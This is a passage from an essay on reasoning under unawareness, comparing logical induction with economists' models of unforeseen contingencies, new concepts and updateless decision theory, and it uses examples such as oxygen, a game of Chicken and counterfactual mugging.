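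We also can't assume that the unknown considerations cancel out. DiGiovanni argues that each discovery should change our view of the ones still unknown, so they can't stay exactly balanced. But the martingale assumption doesn't require balance. If your last five discoveries all counted against the campaign and you expect more of the same, West's rule is to lower your estimate now until you no longer expect it to fall. The disagreement is about whether you can say how far to lower it.

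DiGiovanni proposes using many probability distributions at once. Suppose the campaign has a value of +5 if the considerations you have overlooked favour it and −5 if they don't. One reasonable distribution might weight these possibilities 0.8 and 0.2, for an expected value of 3. Another might reverse the weights, for an expected value of −3. DiGiovanni would call the campaign better than doing nothing, or doing nothing better than the campaign, only if the better option had the higher expected value on every reasonable distribution. Neither does here, so he suspends judgement.

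### Where the two arguments part

West accepts DiGiovanni's first premise and starts his formal argument from it. He denies the third because he thinks an agent can estimate and limit the effect of the considerations it hasn't reached. This also removes much of the motivation for rejecting precise expected values, which is part of the second premise.

DiGiovanni rejects the assumption that *v* and R are definite numbers, though he has no reason to deny Cantelli's inequality itself. He also has grounds to doubt that the largest considerations come first. If you could say only that *v* is between 1 and 2 and R is between 1 and 4, the highest possible probability of a flip would be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.80, the two figures in the table. You would still prefer A, because every value of *v* is positive. But if *v* could be anything from −1 to 2, it would be unclear whether your estimate favored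 A, and so what would count as a flip.

The bookie argument doesn't settle this. It supports a requirement that an agent's estimates fit together over time, which the agent could meet by starting at +2 or at −2. In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni makes a similar reply to critics who say people can lose money through a series of trades if they refuse to rank options. He thinks such arguments might show that we should have some ranking, but that they give us no reason to expect A's consequences to be better than B's.

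Past reversals could in principle help decide the matter, but the two sides count them differently. In the forum thread *What's the clearest example of a complex cluelessness sign flip you're aware of?*, the questioner argued that many supposed discoveries were misjudgements of known risks. People interested in animal welfare had been discussing the switch from beef to smaller animals since at least 2007, and some people had worried before 2015 that publicising the dangers of advanced AI might do harm. A defender of DiGiovanni's argument replied that people may have been only vaguely aware of these risks, and underrated them because they hadn't thought of the particular ways the harm could come about.

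Who is right about this doesn't matter for estimating R, because R includes every change that reflection brings, and misjudging a known risk moves your estimate just as much as overlooking one. The distinction does matter for DiGiovanni's claim that unawareness leaves expected values imprecise, since someone who has only given a known possibility the wrong weight can still state that possibility.

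The questioner also observed that people at effective altruism conferences now discuss more precise versions of the ideas from 2016, with few large and unpredictable jumps. This is some evidence that fewer surprising ideas remain to be found. But the questioner acknowledged that it could also mean people have stopped looking in new places. Another commenter thought the movement was too young to be a good test, and suggested considering the alchemists who developed gunpowder while looking for eternal life.

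DiGiovanni's argument does not apply to everyday decisions. In his view, unawareness prevents us from comparing options only when the result depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. We understand everyday situations much better than the long-run future and have a better record of getting them right. West's method should also work best where people have made many similar decisions and seen the results. The method therefore seems convincing for chess, fairly promising for a doctor or an engineer, and weakest for the choices about the long-run future that DiGiovanni had in mind.

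### Reserving credence for something else

West's method tracks a single number, the estimated advantage of A over B. Philosophers and economists have older ways of preparing for unconceived hypotheses, and these can do some things a martingale can't.

The philosopher Abner Shimony recommended in 1970 that scientists keep some credence in a catch-all hypothesis, so that they could give part of it to a new theory. The martingale condition doesn't ensure that an agent does this, because an agent could meet it while being certain that one of two false theories was true.

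An agent with a catch-all can also notice signs that it has overlooked something. Suppose the food inspector had set aside 1% of her credence for "something else" and split the rest equally between the careful and the careless kitchen. Suppose she had also guessed that, if something else was going on, each strip was as likely to be positive as negative. The probability of five positives would then be 1/32 under the catch-all, but only about 1/3,000 if the kitchen was careless. Her credence in "something else" would rise from 1% to 66%, even though she had not yet thought of contaminated strips.

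But the warning depends on her guess. If she had assumed that "something else" gave positives as rarely as the careless kitchen did, her credence in it would have risen only to 2%. DiGiovanni raises the same difficulty on a larger scale.

A catch-all of this kind gives the unknown a probability but not a value. Karni and Vierø, who introduced reverse Bayesianism, addressed this in *Awareness of unawareness* (2017) by adding a consequence to those a person can describe, to stand for anything she can't yet imagine. Her choices then reveal how likely she thinks it is and how much she would like or dislike it.

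Suppose the patient who can choose a drug or wait values getting well at 1 and staying ill at 0. She thinks the drug has a 70% chance of curing her if nothing unimagined happens, and that waiting has a 30% chance, so waiting is worth 0.30. She also thinks the drug has a 5% chance of doing something she can't imagine. If she values that at −4, the drug is worth 0.95 × 0.70 − 0.05 × 4, or about 0.47, and she should take it. If she fears it more and values it at −10, the drug is worth about 0.17, and she should wait.

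West's *v* must also reflect this worry, but it combines everything in a single number. With Karni and Vierø's model, we can tell whether a person avoids a new drug because she thinks an unimagined effect is likely or because she thinks it would be terrible. In their model, when she discovers an effect she had not imagined, such as deafness, reverse Bayesianism still applies to the states she could already describe, but she may come to think further surprises more or less likely.

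### Learning that you are unaware

Neither method explains why someone should think that there is anything left to discover. Grant and Quiggin (2009), in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, show that this belief is hard to justify in the usual economic models. In their model, people play a game and may be unaware of some of the possible moves. A player believes a statement if it is true in every course of play she considers possible. But she can describe all of those courses of play, so the statement that she has overlooked something is not true in any of them. She therefore never believes that there is a statement she is unaware of.

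A logical inductor avoids this problem because it can refer to its future prices without describing the ideas that will change them. Grant and Quiggin instead let a player use two kinds of induction to go beyond what she strictly believes. She may notice that she was unaware of things in the past and infer that she probably still is. Or she may notice that other people are unaware of things she knows and infer that she is probably unaware of some things too.

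The second kind matters in trade. Suppose an owner can sell a firm for 1. An innovation might raise the firm's value, and a lawsuit might lower it. The buyer has thought only of the innovation and so thinks the firm is worth at least 1, while the owner has thought only of the lawsuit and so thinks it is worth at most 1. In the usual models, both can therefore be willing to trade, even though whatever one gains, the other must lose.

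The buyer can see that the owner has overlooked the innovation. By symmetry, the buyer may have overlooked something the owner knows, possibly a reason not to buy, so the owner's willingness to sell is a reason to be careful. Grant and Quiggin propose a rule they call a heuristic constraint. It says that an agent should not take an action if induction supports the claim that the action will expose the agent to an unforeseen loss. If either party follows the rule, the sale doesn't happen. West's martingale doesn't help, because it concerns what the buyer would conclude from further reflection on the buyer's own information, and that reflection might never reveal the lawsuit.

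Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo suggested adding "virtual moves" to a game to represent whatever the players haven't thought of, much as Karni and Vierø add an unimagined consequence. Players then treat virtual moves like any others when they choose. Grant and Quiggin object that someone who suspects her picture of the situation is incomplete may reasonably refuse to commit to what looks best within it.

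Their own test for inductive support is very easy to pass, because it requires only that a player believes the statement was true at some time in the past and doesn't believe it was ever false. Anyone who has been surprised once will always have inductive support for being unaware of something, because she can never believe that she was aware of everything. A hundred years without a surprise would not remove that support, though it would greatly reduce a sensible estimate of R.

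If people applied the heuristic constraint whenever this test allowed, they would hardly ever do anything. Grant and Quiggin (2012), in a revised version with the same title, acknowledge that such reasoning could be paralysing and suggest that people also use induction to identify "small worlds", situations in which they can reasonably ignore what they may have overlooked and apply ordinary Bayesian decision theory. Buying bread from the same baker every morning is presumably such a situation, unlike buying a firm from a stranger.

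## New concepts, the search for hypotheses, and other agents' awareness

West's method and logical induction both rely on further reasoning to find what an agent has overlooked. But reasoning won't find an idea the agent has no means of expressing. Even an agent that could express the idea may lack the resources to search for it, and may have to deal with people who thought of it first. Logical induction covers none of these cases, so anyone who uses it to model unawareness needs to know whether an extension could.

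### New words for old thoughts

Garrabrant and colleagues choose a logical inductor's language before the first day and never add to it, whereas people learn new words all their lives.

Many new words only abbreviate old ones. In a definitional extension, someone adds a word to a language and defines it in terms the language already had. For example, "prime" can be short for "greater than 1 and divisible only by 1 and itself". You can replace "prime" with its definition wherever it occurs, and the word never lets you prove anything in the old terms that you couldn't have proved without it. An ideal reasoner would give "there are infinitely many primes" the same credence as its translation into the old terms. The computational account can handle such words, because the agent's language could already express the hypotheses they are used to state. "Thue–Morse rule" is one such term, at least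 for an agent that knows about binary digits and odd numbers.

The laboratory assistant who had no concept of an antibiotic may be another such case. Schipper treats "penicillium rubens has antibiotic properties" as an atomic sentence. But if the assistant knows about bacteria, she could already have said that the mould kills them, and "antibiotic" is only a shorter way to say it. Her beliefs about moulds and bacteria might then have determined how to divide her credence of 0.7 in mould. The economists' model describes her the same way as a medieval apothecary who had never heard of bacteria and so could not have expressed the idea in words he already knew.

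### Oxygen

A new primitive term isn't short for any expression in the old language. "Oxygen" looks like an example. A chemist in 1770 knew that metals strongly heated in air turn into powders called calxes, and thought that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. In 1774 Joseph Priestley heated the red calx of mercury and collected a gas in which a candle burned unusually brightly. He called it "dephlogisticated air", a name made entirely from old concepts. Antoine Lavoisier concluded that the gas was an element that combines with burning things, and named it oxygen.

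Our chemist could have spoken in 1770 of "the gas that red calx of mercury gives off when heated". If "oxygen" abbreviates that phrase, the chemist already had the parts of the concept and only needed to put them together. But Lavoisier's followers didn't treat any single description as a definition of the word. The name comes from the Greek for "acid producer", because Lavoisier believed every acid contains oxygen. When chemists found that hydrochloric acid contains none, they gave up the claim about acids and went on talking about oxygen.

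A defender of the computational account has a better reply. The chemist could have considered this sentence:

There is a substance that burning things take up, that makes metals heavier when they turn into calx, and that animals use up when they breathe.

In 1929 the philosopher Frank Ramsey described a general way to rewrite a theory using only old words, by replacing each new term with "there is something that...". The rewritten theory has the same consequences in the old vocabulary. If a chemist before Lavoisier had a method for assigning credences to sentences of this form, that method already covered the main claims of Lavoisier's theory.

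Ramsey's method works only if the old language can describe what the new thing does. The chemist could talk about substances, weight and burning, and so could describe oxygen's role without naming it. An agent that can describe devices only by their chances of printing a 1 can't say that the bits follow some rule. On Carey's account, the method also can't supply concepts like *kangaroo*, because people acquire them by meeting an example. A European in 1600 could have wondered whether any large animal hops and carries its young in a pouch but, having never met a kangaroo, could not have wondered whether two animals were both of *that* kind.

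### A stock of unused predicates

Perhaps the language could include spare words. Garrabrant and colleagues discuss an inductor whose language contains "∈", the symbol for membership in a set, but whose theory has no axioms about it. The usual theory of sets has infinitely many axioms. An agent that gave each of them even odds, independently of the others, would give the first ten together a credence of less than one in a thousand, and all of them together a credence of 0. The limiting prices of a logical inductor avoid this. If a list of axioms is consistent and a program can print it, the limiting price of "the first *n* axioms are all true" stays at or above some fixed positive number, however large *n* is. So if set theory is consistent, the inductor ends up with some credence that "∈" means membership, or at least behaves as if it did.

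We could therefore give the chemist an endless stock of unused predicates, Q1, Q2, Q3 and so on. When Lavoisier's theory arrives, we write it with Q17 in place of "oxygen" and look up its limiting price, which is above 0. The prior then seems to have covered oxygen after all.

However, this gives the wrong number. Suppose the chemist has a credence of 0.2 that some substance does what Lavoisier describes, and is certain that, if so, exactly one of the reserve predicates applies to it. The chemist has to divide the 0.2 among infinitely many predicates, so the shares can't be equal. Perhaps Q1 gets 0.1, Q2 gets 0.05, and each later predicate gets half as much as the one before. Then Q17 gets about 0.0000015. A chemist who labels the new substance Q1 should apparently give the theory a credence of 0.1, while one who labels it Q17 should dismiss it. But the choice of label isn't evidence of anything.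 The right credence is 0.2, which is the credence in the sentence beginning "there is a substance that", and that sentence doesn't use the reserve predicates.

So the reserve is unnecessary if old words can describe the new thing's role. The reserve would have to help when old words can't, and here the defender can argue that a logical inductor needs to know very little about its symbols. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the algorithm receives only reports such as "#8517 is false", and that it learns arithmetic from these alone. For such an agent, a symbol's meaning may consist entirely of its connections with other sentences. Suppose a laboratory buys a new kind of instrument, and the inductor's designers enter its readings under a reserve symbol. The inductor would learn to predict them. It would even have had a prior of sorts, since its limiting prices allow for any series of readings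 that a program can print.

That prior would have been the same for any other instrument, though, because it depends only on how simple the series of readings is, not on what they measure. The designers connected the symbol to this instrument, and a person has no designers to reserve a symbol for kangaroos. Adding symbols gives a new concept a place in the language but doesn't make the old prior a prior about that concept. This gap counts against the computational account itself, at least as an account of all unawareness. It is narrower than the usual examples suggest, because many new words abbreviate old ones or name something that old words could describe.

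### Paying to look

Garrabrant and colleagues also admit that their algorithm does not "think about what to think about". It works through its list of traders in order, whatever question the agent needs to answer. They suggest that another program with limited resources could use a partly trained inductor to identify which mathematical facts are relevant to its problem, and could sometimes decide to train the inductor further. They call this idea purely speculative.

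Economists have studied this kind of decision. In *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, Tirole (2009) considers two parties who must think of what might happen, write clauses for it, and work out what the clauses imply. All of this takes time and effort, so they rely on rules of thumb and leave the contract incomplete. For example, they may not think to link the contract price to the price of oil, although everybody knows that oil can become more expensive.

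In a made-up example, a haulage firm about to sign a contract thinks there is a 10% chance that it has overlooked a problem that would cost it $200,000. For $15,000, a lawyer will look for such problems, with a 60% chance of finding one if it exists. The search would save the firm 0.1 × 0.6 × $200,000, or $12,000, on average, so the firm should sign without it. If the chance of a problem were 20%, the search would save $24,000 and be worth buying. The firm can make this calculation without any idea of what the problem might be, but it needs a probability that there is one, which it might estimate from how its earlier contracts turned out.

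Tirole assumes that the parties could foresee any contingency if they paid enough, though the cost might be prohibitive. This is very close to the computational account, since a party that fails to think of the oil price has all the concepts it needs but hasn't done the thinking. So not all economists attribute unforeseen events to missing concepts.

### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, design an agent that must act on its hypotheses to find out how good they are. The agent makes a series of choices. For each one, it states the reward it expects and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that outputs a recommended option and a promised reward.

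A bounded rational inductive agent must meet two conditions. First, the rewards it expects must not exceed the rewards it gets, on average in the long run. Second, if a program keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing the program by doing what it recommends. The agent may keep rejecting the program only if the total amount by which rewards fall short of the program's predictions in these tests grows without limit.

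Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each program has an account and bids the lower of the reward it promises and its account balance. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. All programs that have joined the auction also receive a small allowance. In one suitable scheme, program *i* gets 1/(*i*² × *n*) in round *n*, starting in round *i* + 1.

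Suppose that in each round the agent can either take a certain 0.6 or bet on a new remote binary digit of pi, which it can't predict. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. Program 1 recommends the certain 0.6 and promises 0.6. Program 2 recommends the bet and promises 0.9. Program 1 can soon afford to bid 0.6 every round, and it breaks even. Program 2 has to save its allowance until round 29 before it can outbid program 1. If the digit is then a 0, program 2 loses all its money and can't try again until round 315. After another failure, it has to wait until about round 3,470. The agent therefore takes the 0.6 nearly every time, though it never rejects the bet for good. This is sensible, because the bet is worth only 0.5 to anyone who can't predict the digits.

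The auction selects which ideas the agent tries out, but not which ones it thinks of. The agent starts running a program only when the program's first allowance arrives, and the allowances follow a fixed timetable, like the traders' starting days in logical induction. From then on, the agent runs the program in every round, even if the program's account is empty.

This timetable could be more flexible. The proof that the agent meets both conditions requires every program's allowances to add up to infinity, and the average amount handed out per round to shrink to 0. An agent could also keep a limited extra fund and spend it after surprising results to let a few new programs join early. It would then behave more like the food inspector.

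Someone could therefore add a directed search, and its absence doesn't threaten the claim that the prior already determined a credence, just as the product of 4,817 and 392 doesn't depend on why you decided to multiply them. But the computational account needs a theory of search to explain why the inspector thought of contamination when she did.

### Knowing what someone else has missed

In the story, the firm's owner has thought only of a lawsuit and the buyer only of an innovation. Schipper adds the assumption that the owner knows the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit, and the buyer knows the owner is unaware of the innovation.

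The model with several state spaces can represent this. The states the owner considers possible belong to a space that covers the lawsuit but not the innovation. In those states, the buyer reasons in a poorer space that covers neither, because the owner's space contains no state in which the buyer has thought of the innovation.

| | Has thought of | Believes the other has thought of |
|---|---|---|
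| Owner | the lawsuit | neither |
| Buyer | the innovation | neither |

So the owner knows that the buyer has overlooked the lawsuit, and concludes that the buyer knows less than the owner does. If the buyer makes an offer, the owner will attribute it to ignorance, and the buyer will explain the owner's acceptance the same way. Knowing about each other's unawareness makes them both more confident, whereas on Grant and Quiggin's view it would make them more careful.

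A logical inductor could represent all this, although Garrabrant and colleagues don't use it for that purpose. Suppose the buyer is also a logical inductor, and the owner knows its program. Then the sentence "the buyer's price list on day 50 contains no sentence about a lawsuit" is a claim about the program's output, and the owner can give it a price before running the program. The owner can also price the sentence "the buyer's list contains a sentence that mine doesn't", which the owner could not suspect in the simple model with two questions. The computational account's best reply is therefore that another agent's unawareness is one more fact about a computation. In practice the buyer would be a person, and the owner would also be uncertain which program described them.

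Agents that predict one another create a problem for the ideal of perfect reasoning. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an offer with two options. The first always pays 1/2. The second pays 1 if the agent's own program, faced with this offer, chooses the first option, and pays 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know which option its program chooses. If it knew that it would choose the first, the second would be worth 1, so it should choose the second. If it knew that it would choose the second, that option would be worth 0, so it should choose the first. No agent can therefore both know every logical truth and choose the better option here. A bounded rational inductive agent avoids this difficulty. Over many such offers, it learns to choose the first option almost every time, because a program that recommends that option with a predicted payoff of 1/2 is always accurate.

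Two of these agents can also learn to cooperate. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 1 and leaves the other with 0. Both agents might cooperate in most rounds and expect 0.5. They then have to test a hypothesis that recommends defecting and predicts a payoff of 1, because that is more than they expect. If the other agent happens to defect in the same rounds, each test yields only 0.2 and the hypothesis builds up a steadily worse record. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, whatever hypotheses the agents consider, they could instead settle close to any other pattern of play that gives each of them more than 0.2 on average. Their lists of hypotheses therefore don't determine what they end up doing, so anyone who says that an agent's method already contained the answer has to count the order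 and timing of its tests as part of the method.

### A price that makes no sense

Another person's behaviour can also reveal that you are missing a concept. Galanis and Kotronis (2019), in *Updating Awareness and Information Aggregation*, study traders who take turns announcing a price for a security. A trader who has never heard of interest rates, for instance, can't tell that another is selling because rates are about to rise.

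In a simplified version of their main example, a security pays $1 in outcome A and nothing in B or C, and the three are equally likely. The actual outcome is A. Trader 1 has learned it isn't B, and trader 2 has learned it isn't C. But trader 2 lacks the concept she would need to understand what trader 1 could have learned, so she assumes trader 1 knows nothing.

1. An uninformed market maker announces a price of 1/3.
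2. Trader 1 announces 1/2, since A and C are equally likely given what trader 1 knows. The rules reward each trader for having a smaller squared error than the previous announcement, so it pays to announce the price you expect to be right.
3. Trader 2 can't explain this. An uninformed trader would have repeated 1/3. She looks for a richer set of concepts in which 1/2 makes sense and finds one in which trader 1 could have ruled out B. Since she has already ruled out C, she announces 1.
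4. Trader 1 realises that the outcome must be A and announces 1 too.

In step 3, trader 2 could instead have decided that trader 1 was being foolish, and they might never have agreed. Galanis and Kotronis assume that awareness updating is minimal, so a trader adds concepts only when she can't explain the prices so far with the ones she has, and adds no more than she needs. They also assume that she never rules out the truth, as far as she can describe it. They prove that under these assumptions the traders agree on a price after finitely many announcements.

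The price the traders agree on may be wrong. Suppose two traders each see a different one of two fair coin tosses, and the security pays $1 if the tosses match. Whatever they see, both expect 50 cents, so their announcements reveal nothing and they agree on 50 cents forever, though the correct price is $1 or $0. To exclude such cases, Galanis and Kotronis require the security to be separable. A security is separable if no prior would lead all traders to announce the same price in every possible state while the security is worth something else in at least one of them. In the standard setting without unawareness, a security that pays out in exactly one state is separable. The condition has to hold for the concepts and information that the traders have at the end, because a separable security may stop being separable when awareness grows.

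Galanis and Kotronis call their assumptions strong. They don't explain how trader 2 finds the missing concept, only what happens if she does. They also give the traders a common prior over the richest state space, and obtain a less aware trader's prior by adding up the probabilities of states she can't tell apart. Unlike the laboratory assistant, trader 2 doesn't have to decide how to divide her old credences when she gains a concept, because the richer prior has already divided them. Awareness growth works the same way on the computational account, although here the economists stipulate it. Without the common prior, two traders might divide their credences differently on gaining the same concept, and could then go on disagreeing.

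In real markets, prices seldom expose a missing concept so clearly. *Insiders Trading on Unknown Unknowns* (Schipper and Zhou, 2021) models traders who haven't thought of some of the items that affect a company's value, and who assume that nobody else has either. Some other people trade for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. An unaware trader can attribute any price to them, so no price seems impossible, although over a very long time the trader might notice that their own estimates were biased. In a version where all informed traders see the same signal, the more aware ones choose to tell the rest about items they haven't thought of when the price is too high or too low given that signal.

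### Separate minds and a single mind

Logical induction is also a market, but its traders are all parts of one agent. They all see the same prices, and those prices are the agent's beliefs. Each trader is a program that never changes, so it can't gain a concept or wonder what another trader has noticed.

The traders in Galanis and Kotronis's model change their minds, but under a mild condition they gain only concepts that another trader already had, so the group as a whole never thinks of anything new. Their result explains how an idea can spread from one person to another, while logical induction offers a model of how the first person might have got it.

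Someone could combine the two by giving several logical inductors access to one another's prices. If they all used the same language, a surprising price from one could lead the others to run certain traders earlier than planned, which would be another way of directing their search. A difficulty arises only if their languages differ. One inductor might learn that another has put a high price on a sentence containing an unfamiliar symbol, and even that the other's traders have profited from that sentence, but still be unable to work out from its own prior what the symbol is for.

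## Commitments made before the hypothesis was conceived

An updateless agent follows the policy that looks best according to its prior, whatever it has since observed. Suppose it later thinks of a possibility that would have made a different policy look better. Whether it should switch policies depends partly on whether the thought is a new idea, a correction to its prior, or more information that it resolved not to act on.

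### Alice's game of Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or dare (drive straight on). Macé and colleagues imagine a version in which Alice plays against a predictor. The predictor moves first, having correctly predicted how Alice will respond. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves after the predictor dares, and −10 if they crash.

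Once the predictor has dared, Alice does better by swerving. But a normal predictor that foresees this will dare, and she will get −1. If she is instead committed to daring no matter what she sees, a normal predictor will swerve, and she will get 0. So she has good reason to commit to daring before the game starts.

Another type of predictor dares whatever it foresees. Macé and colleagues call this type crazy, though it need not be irrational. It might, for example, have committed itself because of a principle of fairness that Alice has never heard of. If Alice's prior probability for a crazy predictor is *p*, her two policies have these expected values:

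- Dare whatever happens: 0 × (1 − *p*) − 10 × *p* = −10*p*
- Swerve if the predictor dares: −1, because both types will dare

So she should plan to swerve if *p* is above 1/10.

Suppose Alice commits to daring before she has thought of crazy predictors. She is sure the predictor will swerve. When it dares instead, it occurs to her for the first time that it might be crazy.

If Alice is closed-minded, she ignores the new idea and drives on. If she updates on what she has seen, she swerves, but loses the advantage of being updateless, because a normal predictor would have foreseen the swerve and driven on. Macé and colleagues prefer open-minded updatelessness, in which Alice asks what prior she should have started with, given everything she can now conceive of. She then follows the policy that looks best from that prior, among those that fit what she has already done.

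The dare made Alice think of crazy predictors, but she does not count it as evidence that she is facing one. If she thinks she should have given each type a prior of 1/2, daring is worth −5, so she swerves. If she works out how crazy predictors might come to exist and decides that *p* should have been 0.04, daring is worth −0.4, so she dares. She does this even though a normal predictor would have foreseen her daring and swerved, which means she is now certain to crash. Open-mindedness has a drawback when *p* is above 1/10, since a normal predictor might dare on purpose to make her think of crazy ones, but Macé and colleagues think this is worth accepting.

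They leave open what determines the prior Alice "should have" had. On the computational account, that prior is the probability her own method already gave to crazy predictors before she had calculated it. But this answer creates a new difficulty.

### Two prices for the same hypothesis

Suppose Alice's credences are the prices of a logical inductor. On day 10, when she makes her commitment, the sentence "this predictor is crazy" has a price of 0.02, because only a few crude traders have traded it. By day 1,000, traders that model how such predictors are built have joined the market and the price is 0.30, though Alice has observed nothing new. She then meets the predictor, and it dares.

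| What Alice takes into account | Probability of a crazy predictor | Value of daring | Value of swerving | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her reasoning up to day 10 | 0.02 | −0.2 | −1 | dares |
| Her reasoning up to day 1,000 | 0.30 | −3 | −1 | swerves |

If Alice is updateless only about observations, she can use all the reasoning she has done, so she swerves. If she is also updateless about logical facts, she apparently has to treat the later price like any other information that arrived after her commitment. She then uses the earlier price of 0.02 and keeps daring, although she now expects this policy to lose three times as much as the alternative.

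The language-based account avoids this dilemma, because if Alice lacked the concept of a crazy predictor on day 10, she had no credence about one to be loyal to. On the computational account, we have to decide which stage of an unfinished calculation counts as her prior.

She may do worse if she uses all her reasoning. If she knows the predictor's program, she could calculate that it will dare without waiting to see it. If she acts on that calculation, she will swerve, and a normal predictor that foresees this will dare, just as it would if she updated on what she saw. She benefits from reasoning about which type of predictor she faces, but may be harmed by reasoning about what it will do. Both kinds of reasoning produce logical discoveries, so a policy of always using such discoveries, or of never using them, will sometimes serve her badly.

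### A bet on a digit of pi

Decision theorists usually study updatelessness about logical facts with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, provided you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100, or $4,950. An updateless agent therefore pays when the coin lands tails, although by then it has nothing to gain.

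Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks you for $100. If it is odd, Omega rewards you if you would have paid had it been even. The digit is 8, so Omega asks for the money. Someone who hadn't calculated the digit would have considered both cases equally likely and valued the policy of paying at $4,950, as before.

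*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a forum post, gives a reason to pay. If you had to write an agent's decision procedure now, when you can't calculate the digit but the agent later could, you would probably make the agent pay even when it has a proof that the digit has the losing value. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, which reports discussions at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also holds that an agent too weak to compute the digit should agree to pay.

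Unlike the coin, which could have landed heads, the digit could not have been odd, so it is unclear what Omega is supposed to predict. Nesov suggests treating the agent as a program, so that Omega can find the step that computes whether the digit is even, replace its output with the opposite answer, and run the rest to see whether the agent pays.

A commenter on Nesov's post asked whether you should also pay if the bet is on whether 0 is even, and how Omega would work out what you would do if 0 weren't even. The commenter concluded that such questions have no objective answer, because the result depends on how Omega is programmed. But there is a definite answer to what you would do if someone *told* you that the digit was odd, since Omega could run your program with that message as its input. The reply was that a remote digit of pi is fairly easy to isolate because it affects very little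 else in your mind, whereas the evenness of 0 is involved in almost everything you know about numbers. If this is right, being updateless about a logical fact makes good sense only if the fact is sufficiently isolated from the rest of the agent's reasoning.

### Using early prices to choose a policy

Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes a method that lets the agent use its later reasoning. The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses the early prices to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the inductor's later prices as input and outputs an action. If the early prices give even odds on the digit of pi, the agent chooses a policy of paying Omega and sticks to it after the later prices reveal the digit.

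Alice could use this method too. Suppose that on day 10 her inductor gives a 5% chance that "this predictor is crazy" will cost 0.30 on day 1,000, and a 95% chance that it will cost about 0.005. These average to her current price of 0.02. Suppose also that a normal predictor can foresee which price she will reach. She then compares two policies:

- **Always dare.** This is worth −10 × 0.02, or −0.20.
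- **Swerve only if the later price is above 0.10.** There is a 5% chance that she will plan to swerve, which costs 1, and a 95% chance that she will dare, which costs about 0.05 on average. The total is about −0.10.

Judged by her day-10 prices, it is therefore better to let the day-1,000 price decide. An agent that is updateless about logical facts can still use a logical discovery, as long as doing so looks best by its early credences. Even if Alice hasn't thought of crazy predictors by day 10, she could then adopt the policy "on day 1,000, choose whatever policy looks best from that day's prices, without using the predictor's move", which is very close to open-minded updatelessness.

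But Alice's choice now depends on the early prices. If the sentence about crazy predictors is still missing from the list on day 10, its default price is 0. Always daring then seems to have no downside, while deciding later seems only to risk swerving for no reason. Alice would lock herself into daring because her inductor hadn't yet priced the possibility that makes daring dangerous.

Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because it doesn't specify how early the early stage should be. If the stage is very early, the agent can be updateless about digits that are fairly easy to compute, but it also has to take crazier possibilities seriously. If the stage is late, the prices will be more sensible, but they may already reveal the digit, and then the agent will refuse to pay. He asks whether there is a principled way to avoid both "the chaos of a too-early market state" and knowledge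 that the agent needs to be updateless about.

A commenter on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* suggested adding an earlier stage to choose how to use the early one. Another replied that adding stages doesn't remove the trade-off, because the agent still has to make its first choice with its least sensible prices. On this view, the problem has no general solution. An early state is chaotic when the agent has used too little information, and a late state is dangerous when it has used too much. To know where to stop, the agent would need to have already considered all the information, or have a lucky prior.

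This seems right in general, but particular cases may be easier. Alice wants a good estimate of how common crazy predictors are before she calculates what this predictor will do. An agent could well learn these things in that order, since the estimate requires only rough generalisations and the calculation may require a long simulation. But the logical induction criterion doesn't guarantee that order.

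### Inductors that see no theorems

A Bayesian who wants to be updateless can go back to the credences it had before it saw the evidence. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Scott Garrabrant points out that a logical inductor has no such prior. He thinks this matters well beyond contrived bets. For example, people who have no secret may still want to refuse to answer questions, so that their refusal would reveal nothing if they did have one. To follow such a policy, they have to care about what they would do if they knew something they don't.

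Universal inductors once seemed a promising way to supply the missing prior. A universal inductor doesn't receive theorems from a deductive process. To use it to reason about arithmetic, you conditionalise its probabilities on theorems of arithmetic, and the resulting probabilities behave like those of an ordinary logical inductor. Before this step, its probabilities look like a prior that doesn't include any mathematics.

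*Doubts about Updatelessness*, a post based on a discussion with Demski, works out how such an agent would bet on a digit of pi. Suppose Omega pays $2 if a distant binary digit is a 1, provided the agent would have paid $1 if the digit had been a 0. The agent has conditionalised on so many earlier digits that it has recognised the pattern and is almost certain of the distant one. If that digit is a 1, the agent adopts a policy of paying on a 0, which it expects never to have to do, and receives $2. If the digit is a 0, it adopts a policy of refusing and loses nothing. The agent therefore gets the best possible result by using the logical fact.

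It works only if Omega can make sense of what the agent would do if the digit were different. A universal inductor has traders that calculate pi by every efficient method, including encrypted calculations, random simulations and programs that check themselves for errors. If Omega changes the digit in one calculation, the others will contradict it. To change the digit consistently, Omega would have to alter more and more of mathematics.

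Omega could instead change only the calculations it can find. But then two agents with the same beliefs and the same policy might get different rewards, because one calculates pi in a way that Omega doesn't recognise. The post therefore calls the bet unfair, and concludes that logical updatelessness has more to do with controlling the computation a predictor runs than with caring about mathematically impossible worlds. Garrabrant also says that universal inductors don't work as a prior for updateless agents, so the computational account has no obvious candidate for the fixed prior that Alice is supposed to consult.

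### What the predictor takes as given

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) start from the same problem in *Understanding Trust*. They describe the "prior" of an agent with limited computing power as "terrible", because a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. They don't want an agent's bad early beliefs to interfere too much once it has better ones, and they use another version of counterfactual mugging to explain when limiting this interference is reasonable.

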